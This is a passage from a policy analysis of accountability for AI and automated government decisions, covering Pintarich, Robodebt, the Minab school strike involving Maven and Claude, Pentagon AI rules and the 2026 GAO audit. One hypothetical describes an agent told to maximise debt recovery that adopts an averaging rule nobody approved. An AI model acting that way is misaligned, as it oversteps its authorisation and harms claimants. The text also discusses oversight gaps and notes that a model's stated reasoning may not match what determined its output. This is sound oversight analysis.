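In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. After some telephone calls, an officer in Hobart entered details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich used the letter to obtain a bank loan and paid on time. The following May the office demanded another A$344,604.90.

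The officer testified that he had never decided to waive the interest. He had the legal authority to waive it, delegated from the Commissioner of Taxation, but wrongly believed that such a large amount needed a more senior officer's approval.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation". Because the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, nobody had made the decision that the letter announced. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought the situation "unlikely to arise very often".

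Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether people outside the agency would understand the letter as a decision. He reasoned that if the officer had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typing error, the office could not have disowned the letter by pointing to what the officer had meant. Kerr also thought that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Some Australian statutes already treat a computer program's decision as the agency's own. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018), so the majority's view stands.

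For AI agents, Kerr has the better argument. If an agent assesses a claim and sends the letter without any official considering it, the majority's reasoning implies that nobody has made a decision, unless a statute treats the agent's output as the agency's decision. The agency could then go back on a letter that granted a payment. A person who received a demand might owe nothing, but might struggle to identify a decision to appeal. Adding human approval may not help much, since an officer who approves hundreds of letters without reading them is in much the same position as the officer in Hobart.

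A later court could avoid this result, because the majority conceded that its description of a decision might not suit every legal issue, and the facts were unusual. But the majority's confidence that such cases would be rare is hard to extend to software that routinely writes letters.

### Replacing the formula with an agent

An agent would probably have treated the woman in the example better than Robodebt did. It could read her final payslip, ask her former employer when she left, and see that her reports of no income matched the dates. It could then close the case or, if one fortnight did not match, write to her about it. Administrative law favours such individual attention, and cost is a common reason people do not get it. Human staff could have made the same checks for Robodebt, but Holmes found that public servants were eager to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

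However, an agent's mistakes would be harder to prove. Robodebt made the same error in every case, so critics could work through an example on paper, and a court could cover hundreds of thousands of people with one declaration. An agent might accept a bank statement from one claimant and reject a similar one from the next because of the wording of a covering letter, or simply because its output varies between runs. Without a formula to put before a judge, lawyers would have to demonstrate a pattern, perhaps by running many files twice with a single detail changed. They would need access to the version of the system that made the decisions.

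Human caseworkers are inconsistent too, but the legal system has ways to handle this. A tribunal can at least ask caseworkers why they decided two cases differently.

Reasons for each decision would help, though less than they seem to. If an agent writes that a payslip shows earnings in March, a tribunal can check the payslip, whether or not that was the agent's real reason. But the tribunal cannot see a factor the agent left out. If the agent had been harsher on people from a particular suburb, each letter might still cite accurate evidence and look fair by itself.

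An agent told to recover as much money as possible might, without being instructed to, average incomes whenever payslips were missing, a rule that no minister or lawyer had approved. Santoro would deal with this before deployment by limiting what a system may optimise, setting thresholds that trigger human review, and making suppliers demonstrate these limits before they win a contract. Robodebt supports acting that early, because the decisive failures came before the first notice went out. It fits less well with his view that a human reviewer preserved accountability in earlier, simpler systems, where people could see who exercised judgement. Robodebt was simpler than any of the systems he discusses, and it still took a Royal Commission to establish who had known what.

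Australia's technical standard for AI in government addresses part of the problem. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", meaning that people inside and outside government can trace and inspect the decisions and processes behind an AI system, from its original requirements to its effects in use. The suggested logs would record the system's version and any change to it, including who made the change, on what authority and why. For Robodebt, such logs might have recorded who was responsible for the averaging rule and how they justified it.

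Auditability is mandatory, but the specific measures are listed as things it "may include". One is "enabling or disabling the capture of system inputs and outputs", which apparently leaves the choice to the agency. For an agent that decides on benefits, those inputs and outputs are most of the case file. A claimant who says the agent ignored her payslip cannot prove it if the agency did not keep the agent's inputs.

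Better logs would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because its critics already knew how the formula worked. They did not have the legal advice of November 2014. The standard suggests that agencies keep documentation showing that a system complies with relevant legislation, which would have been the most useful document here. It also suggests that agencies agree on this documentation with the official accountable for the system, but an official prepared to stay silent about a misleading proposal might also have agreed to inaccurate documentation.

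## The strike on the Minab school and the unpublished investigation

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US forces were using an AI platform, the Maven Smart System, to help select targets, so the strike is a test of whether a military can account for a decision that software helped to prepare. The Pentagon has kept its findings on Minab secret, whereas a Royal Commission eventually published what Australian officials had known about Robodebt. Nearly everything the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

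### The school and the dead

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), when teachers in Minab heard that Tehran was being bombed, they called parents to ask them to pick up their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 175. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final figure as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media settled on 168. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe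 of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Iranian officials have also given a figure of more than 175. The figures of 156 and 157 are probably the most reliable because they come from the most detailed counts. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong even without the Pentagon's confirmation. Bellingcat, an open-source research group, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting beside the school, and Iranian state media later showed fragments of one, as ProPublica reported. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The number that hit the school is less certain. Bloomberg's sources said two struck the building and its grounds, while the Associated Press could not verify a number.

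The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall appeared between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

### What officials have said and what has leaked

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump said in March that Iran had done it, and on 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us." The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised the report "when the appropriate time is right". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directs the war, testified in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base, a description that leaves out the wall.

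In March, Cooper said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders make decisions faster than the enemy could react, as quoted by O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the aggregator Particle News, reports that he insisted humans had approved the strike. He was more likely talking about targeting in general, since his command had not acknowledged hitting the school. Either way, the statement does not identify who approved this target or what that person knew.

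The New York Times, citing anonymous officials, reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to the summary in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), Central Command officers had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An anonymous US official later told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who develop targets never learned of it.

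Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the internal review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised it for a newsletter hostile to the administration. A satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, so Erfan's headline, which names only AI, overstates the finding.

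Under Hegseth the Pentagon removed roughly 90 per cent of its specialists in preventing civilian harm, who might have caught the mistake. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No specialist of this kind reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

In the leaked accounts, the database entry was consistently described as out of date, with a correction existing somewhere else, so this is the best-supported part of the story. The leaks are still weaker evidence than a published report, because different news organisations may have talked to the same officials, and an official at Central Command has an obvious reason to blame another agency's database. According to The Decoder, the Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address the reported flaws when reporters asked, and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

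### Maven and the language model

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven, which the software company Palantir built, as a data-fusion and decision-support program. Military planners first choose which datasets it uses. Maven combines the data, proposes targets, ranks them by strategic importance and helps match a weapon to each one. A person is then supposed to accept or reject the proposal. As described, Maven supports decisions within a fixed workflow and is not an agent.

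Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Anthropic says national security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other uses. Claude may have summarised the file on the Minab compound, helped to rank it, or never processed it.

The legal scholar Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, thought Claude was unlikely to have been the primary cause. She relied on New York Times reporting that the military had not necessarily used Maven's Claude-powered tools for this attack. Her conclusion fits what is known about the database, but the reporting does not rule out that the tools were used. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify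 the school as a target, a question only the Pentagon can answer.

### The pace of review

The campaign hit about 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, so one person reviewing every target without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. The Next Web attributes all the targets to Central Command, while O'Connor describes a joint operation with Israel, in which case American staff had fewer to check.

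The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers, which nobody has published. Ten people working round the clock would have had 14 minutes per target, and a hundred would have had nearly two and a half hours. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 14 people would have had to be working at all times. By 6 April the total had reportedly reached 13,000, or about 340 a day, which would give a single reviewer a little over four minutes per target.

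The military also could have done some of its checking before the first day. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Hegseth that the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). If that is right, the military had years to remove the school and did not. Bloomberg's sources described a final rush, in which the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and staff used Maven to do hours of work on the target lists in minutes.

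The only known staffing figure is for Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one. Working around the clock, one person could have spent 86 seconds on each of the first day's targets. Ten people could have spent 14 minutes on each, which is probably enough time to open a recent satellite image and notice a playground.

This matters for Cooper's assurance about human approval. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review targets that meaningful human control is difficult to ensure. If an officer had a minute to approve a target and saw only an entry describing a military compound, an investigator would learn almost nothing from the approval, even if it was genuine.

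### What the suppliers can know

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision had been obeyed. The Next Web observed that the two statements are hard to reconcile. Without knowing how the military used the model, Amodei could at best take the Pentagon's word that a person had made the final decision.

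Anthropic had told a court much the same thing in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said in a filing that it had no visibility into its technology, and no "kill switch" for it, once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic had a legal interest in arguing this, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, accusing it of interfering in how the military used its models. But the claim is plausible for software that runs on classified networks.

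Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault for the error.

Anthropic could still tell an investigator how reliably a given version of Claude summarises an intelligence file, and Palantir could explain when Maven displays a warning. But neither company could describe what an officer saw on 28 February unless the military shared its records, so even engineers willing to testify might have little to say about the strike itself.

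### An investigation that nobody outside can read

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), an unnamed official said it would take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Central Command, which was running the war, had commissioned the inquiry and was reviewing the findings by early July. The military therefore controlled the first judgement of its own conduct, as it had after Kunduz.

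The military almost always conducts a separate intelligence review immediately after a noteworthy strike, but it had not begun one by early July, sources told CNN. They also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the contents of the investigators' interviews. Protecting witness statements during an inquiry can be justified, but the restriction meant that commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could not use those statements to avoid repeating the mistake. Confidentiality also does not explain the delay to the intelligence review.

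Congress has more power over the Pentagon than any other outside body, but it made little progress. In June, senators sought to block Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the department submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Losing the funds would have been at least a small consequence for him.

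Senators made the other demands in letters. On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the "complete and unredacted investigation" and an unclassified version for the public, and gave the administration a week (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In response, a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was ongoing. Later that month Kaine sent a letter setting a deadline of 14 August and asking who else still had to review the report. Mike Rounds, a Republican member of the Armed Services Committee, also complained, telling the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information.

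On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. According to the summary by Crust News, which is openly critical of the administration, the report had been nearly finished for months. If so, the department's statements that the investigation was "ongoing" were true only in a narrow sense. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

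Nearly nine months had passed. By comparison, the military had admitted its mistake in Kabul within three weeks and published the Kunduz report in under seven months. The delay may have a legitimate cause, such as protecting intelligence sources during a war. None of the accounts attributes it to difficulty in working out what the software did. The leaked evidence suggests that investigators answered much of the second question, about what people knew and did, and that their superiors then withheld the answer.

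Outside bodies have meanwhile had to judge the strike's lawfulness on partial evidence. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch concluded from the reported findings that US forces had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. Such a failure violates those laws, but a war crime also requires intent or recklessness. Bo argues that the failure to verify was so obvious and its result so foreseeable that the people responsible could hardly deny they had at least accepted the risk.

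In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Reasonable grounds fall well short of proof at a criminal trial, and the mission presumably lacked Central Command's records. Recklessness in particular depends on what individual officers saw. An officer who dismissed a warning that the intelligence was years old would have a much weaker defense than one whose screen showed no warning.

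### Did AI hide the error?

Many people blamed AI immediately after the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejected that claim, relying on unnamed sources. Lawfare argued that the problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI had a part in it.

They are right about where the error came from. The building had been part of the military base until about a decade earlier, when it became a school. An analyst noticed the change, but the correction sat in a separate system. None of this required AI. The crew over Kunduz also lacked a location that other parts of the military had on file. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the Pentagon's list of protected sites was well known to be out of date.

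The leaks conflict on how the old error got past the checks of February 2026. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. This would be a case of over-trust, in which people skip a check because they believe software has performed it. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

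Both could be true if CNN's sources meant a different program from Maven, or if the warnings concerned only the age of an entry, while staff expected Maven to detect that newer images contradicted it. If old entries were common, officers may also have become used to dismissing the warnings, though no source has reported this.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target is too narrow, because AI can amplify an institution's existing failures. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

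This explanation fits the evidence better than either of the simple ones. Maven helped a command prepare targets faster than its few remaining specialists could have checked them, and the school could have stayed on the list without a language model misreading anything. This doesn't shift the blame to the software, because commanders chose the number of targets and Hegseth cut the staff.

Software could also have caught the mistake. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This suggests that the missing check was feasible, though it does not prove that Palantir was at fault in February.

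To choose between the leaked accounts, an investigator would need a record of which warnings appeared for this target and who dismissed them. Knowing whether anyone opened a recent image before approving the coordinates would also help. Central Command's investigators have already interviewed the people involved, so the Pentagon may well have this information.

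## The Pentagon's rules for military AI and the 2026 audit of them

Central Command's investigators can establish which warnings the software showed before the Minab strike only if it was set up to store them. A US military requirement to store such warnings could come from departmental policy on AI, from a directive on autonomous weapons, or from Congress. The policy covers all military AI but is closer to advice than to an order, while the directive is an order that covers only weapons. Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on how it applies the directive, although in 2026 committees in both chambers drafted stronger rules.

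### Principles and tenets

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles, under which the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability and governability relate most directly to accountability.

The Pentagon considers a system traceable if its methods, data sources and design documents are open to audit and the relevant staff understand how it works. This definition mostly concerns the system as a whole, whereas an investigator usually starts from a single output. A developer could thoroughly document the design of a planning agent that keeps no record of what it recommended on a particular night.

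A governable system lets people notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. This requirement is more about control than accountability, but it affects who can be held accountable afterwards, because a commander who had no means of stopping a system has a reasonable defence.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and set out six tenets for putting them into practice. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use the systems, managing products over their whole life, validating requirements, cooperation with allies and other partners, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance,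 and the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

The tenets encourage monitoring but do not specify what a system has to log. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO audit, called them a memo and "not a department instruction" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), though she said the department had signalled that its staff should implement them. An official who builds a planning tool without monitoring would therefore be going against the department's wishes, but might not be disobeying an order.

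### Directive 3000.09

Weapons come under a stricter document, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It mainly covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected.

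Both kinds must be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define what level is appropriate. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains in *The NDAA*, a commentary on defence legislation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), that the phrase requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control, so the weapon may then operate by itself.

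Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a valley and attack any air-defence radar it finds. As Sayler reads the rules, the commander must judge whether the valley is suitable for such a weapon and whether civilians are likely to be near its targets, but need not approve each radar it attacks. If the drone destroys a weather station instead, the commander can explain why it was in the valley, but any explanation of why it attacked the weather station has to come from the drone's data and its designers.

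An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews unless it is exempt. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before deployment, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Any of these officials can request a waiver if there is an "urgent military need", and the deputy secretary decides whether to grant it.

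The reviews show clearly who had authority to develop and field a type of weapon, but they cannot show who had authority for a particular attack or what that person knew. They also do not rule out any type of weapon in advance. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The directive sets requirements that senior officials can apply or waive.

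### The push for speed in 2026

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. According to the strategy, the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The 2022 plan was also meant to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops would take up AI sooner if they had reason to trust it. The January strategy put less weight on earning that trust first.

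It also changed what the Pentagon means by Responsible AI. GAO reports that the term now includes using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy lists what a supplier's customers may not do with its product. In February the department had a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. Basumallik and colleagues report that Directive 3000.09 featured prominently in it.

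A supplier's usage policy is a poor substitute for public rules, especially if the supplier cannot see how the military uses its model. But once that policy is gone, the only written limits are the law and the Pentagon's own rules, and the Pentagon can change those rules itself.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order came in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). One stated aim was to adopt AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". Another was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that Senator Gallego's office quoted when objecting to a hasty rewrite. Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how he would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited human judgement.

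The two aims are compatible in principle. An agent can stay within the chain of command, in the sense that an officer with the right authority approves everything it does, even if it had very little testing before it reached that officer.

The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 entitles Congress's defence committees to a briefing on any change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The department is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The number of weapons subject to the directive will therefore probably grow.

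### What Congress requires, and what it has considered

Congress usually legislates on these matters through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes every year. Section 1061 of the act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the department expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. An earlier act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

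These provisions come closer to accountability as Bovens defines it than anything in the tenets, because a body outside the department receives an explanation and can question it. However, they cover permission to field a weapon, not its use. Basumallik and colleagues also found that the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, so an urgent exception could last for years without attracting attention.

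The 2026 act also has a section on AI models in general, which requires a team led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to produce a standard way of assessing them, including their compliance with ethical principles, by June 2027. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. A planning agent used by 80 staff officers in one headquarters would not count as major, even if they were using it to plan a war. The act leaves it unclear how far the assessment would apply to smaller systems.

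The committees went further for 2027. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, and would require "procedures to identify the human commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force with autonomous or AI-enabled systems. This wording separates roles that different people may hold. Nobody outside the US government knows who authorised the strike on the Minab school. Under such a rule, the department would at least have to keep that person's name on file.

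A name shows only who had authority. At Kunduz, investigators knew almost at once which commander had requested fire, but they needed recordings and interviews to work out what he knew and whether the reason he gave was true.

A May 2026 subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* calls for "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" but leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. It also calls for procedures for fielding systems rapidly after a material change to their software, models or data. For agents, which suppliers update often, this provision may matter as much as the first approval.

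The Senate committee's June draft was more specific. It would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Republicans accepted the language, which largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill, published by Senator Coons's office (2026), would also make the governable principle a legal duty by requiring a means for people to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

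Records of data would help an investigator a great deal. If an agent had proposed the school as a target, they would show which database entry it used and how old the entry was. Records of "logic" are harder to specify. In a program that follows fixed rules, the logic is the list of rules that applied. In a language model, the nearest readable equivalent is the model's stated reasoning, which may not reflect what determined the output. A contractor could therefore comply with the clause by storing plausible explanations, whether or not they are accurate.

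It is also somewhat unclear who would enforce the Senate's standards. The Senate's text relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that systems work against realistic, adaptive opponents, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) concludes that the congressional proposals left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

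On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise bill, not yet law, that the two chambers had negotiated. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) treat autonomy mainly as something to acquire or test, with sections on unmanned vessels and drone-centred reconnaissance units. The House put its policy on AI and the use of force in a separate title on cyberspace. The committee drafts show what each side wanted before the negotiations, but not which clauses survived.

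### The audit of October 2026

GAO published its audit on 14 October. It surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, one each, in selected parts of the department. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, and some of the others processed surveillance or supported tactical decisions. Most of the officials reported "at least initial steps" towards following the tenets. NPR reported these less comfortable answers:

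- Four officials said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.
- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment.

The last answer is arguably a good sign, because a team has to look for risks to find them. It would be useful to know whether the other four teams looked.

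Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. Officials told GAO in February that the department had 378 AI use cases, so the survey covered fewer than 3 per cent of them. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, finding a problem in four of them would be statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. GAO selected the components it examined, which makes any projection even less reliable. The totals also do not show whether the agentic projects did better or worse than the others.

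Even this small sample is enough to suggest that not every project was following the tenets, because four officials said their own projects were not. Their answers are fairly credible, since people seldom volunteer that their project falls short of official policy. The favourable answers deserve more caution for the same reason.

Czyz also pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that has barely started may not have a monitoring plan, so "don't know" could be an honest answer. But teams need to plan monitoring early. If they don't decide about logging until deployment, there may be no records to examine from the system's first months of use.

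In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that supports Responsible AI, and by February 2026 it had filled three. GAO reported that it was unlikely to fill the rest. The division provides guidance and expertise and is not meant to inspect every project, but with 378 use cases there were 126 for each member of staff. Officials in the survey said that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help them comply.

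The office above the division has also moved down the hierarchy. Its head, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is developing technology. This adds a layer between the person responsible for the tenets and the people who could enforce them, though it does not necessarily weaken oversight.

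GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum in which its components discuss Responsible AI, and that it address the shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days later. GAO, which cannot impose consequences itself, also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to implement earlier recommendations on similar problems.

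### An agent that fires nothing

A planning agent reads intelligence, drafts courses of action and perhaps ranks targets, and then a person gives the orders. Because the agent does not engage targets itself, it is not a weapon under Directive 3000.09. Unless it is part of a weapon system, it can go into service without either senior review, and since it needs no waiver, Congress receives no notice under section 1061.

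| Rule | Record it calls for | Force | Does it cover a planning agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents | Policy memorandum | Yes |
| Tenets (2021) | Monitoring, with no set contents | Policy memorandum | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior approvals for a type of weapon | Binding in the Pentagon, but open to waiver | Not by itself |
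| Section 1061 | Written notice of each waiver, with the reason | Law | No |
| House committee text | Responsible commanders; audit requirements that the Pentagon would define | Draft | Yes, if it influences the use of force |
| Senate committee text | Target selection data and logic; incidents | Draft | Probably, if it supports targeting |

The Minab strike shows how little the directive covers. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen, so the directive would hardly have applied to the attack on the school, however much Maven contributed to the target list. The same is true of Agent Network, the programme meant to present commanders with options, as long as its agents only present them.

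This matters more because the directive depends so heavily on what happens before a weapon is released. In Sayler's account, human judgement consists of decisions about how, when, where and why to use force, and these are the decisions a planning agent prepares. A headquarters could comply fully with the directive, with a person making every choice it requires, while an agent that no senior official had reviewed determined what that person saw.

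The House draft would extend policy to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. The draft's listed uses include operational planning, target development and "weaponeering", the matching of weapons to targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### New definitions or existing duties

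People disagreed about the directive's terms before headquarters began using AI agents. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and proposes updating the existing definitions. An update could help officials decide when a target-ranking program and a missile are so closely connected that they form one weapon system. If software picks the target and passes it to a launcher, and an officer has two seconds to object, calling the software a mere planning tool seems artificial.

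But calling every planning agent a weapon would be a mistake. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to review programs that schedule fuel deliveries, and would soon approve them without much thought. The House's separate category seems better, although the phrase "materially influence" is broad enough to include a weather forecast. To address this, the draft would let the Pentagon sort systems by criteria such as operational consequence and set different requirements for each group, so much would depend on how the Pentagon sorted them.

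The alternative is to leave the definitions alone and rely on the duties that commanders already have. A US Army commander is responsible for everything the command does or fails to do, whether the staff used an agent, a spreadsheet or a paper map. The law of war requires an attacker to verify targets in all these cases. These duties still apply when the technology changes, and a commander cannot avoid them by arguing that a system fell outside a definition. Separate rules for AI might even weaken them if officers came to treat a certified agent's output as already verified. The House committee evidently saw some merit in this approach, since it wrote of preserving "existing human command responsibility".

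This argument is right that the commander must answer for an operation, and no new definition of autonomy would improve on that rule. It is weaker on whether the commander will be able to explain what happened. The commander's duty to answer does not require a contractor to store an agent's inputs or a headquarters to keep the version of the model it used that day. A commander could therefore accept full responsibility for a strike and still be unable to tell an investigator why the agent had put the building on the target list.

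A duty to keep records would fill that gap without changing who is responsible, so for an investigator the Senate's clause is the most useful of the 2026 proposals. Its wording may be too narrow for agents that divide up their work. In the scenario from Richard and colleagues, one sub-agent models strike options while another estimates supplies. Records of "target selection data and logic" would cover the strike options, but perhaps not the mistaken supply estimate that ruled out the better ones.

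## The EU AI Act applied to an agent that decides benefit claims

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires logs for many civilian AI systems, including those that decide welfare claims. It also requires human oversight and gives people a right to an explanation.

Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country uses an orchestrator with three sub-agents. One gathers documents, one assesses eligibility and one drafts the decision, which an official approves. A woman applies for housing support, which is open to people who earned less than €17,000 in the past year. She earned €1,500 a month for 11 months and then lost her job, so her income was €16,500. The document agent finds her 11 payslips but summarises them as "employed, €1,500 a month". The eligibility agent multiplies by 12, gets €18,000 and finds her ineligible. The drafting agent writes a refusal, and the official approves it.

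### Whether the duties apply, and when

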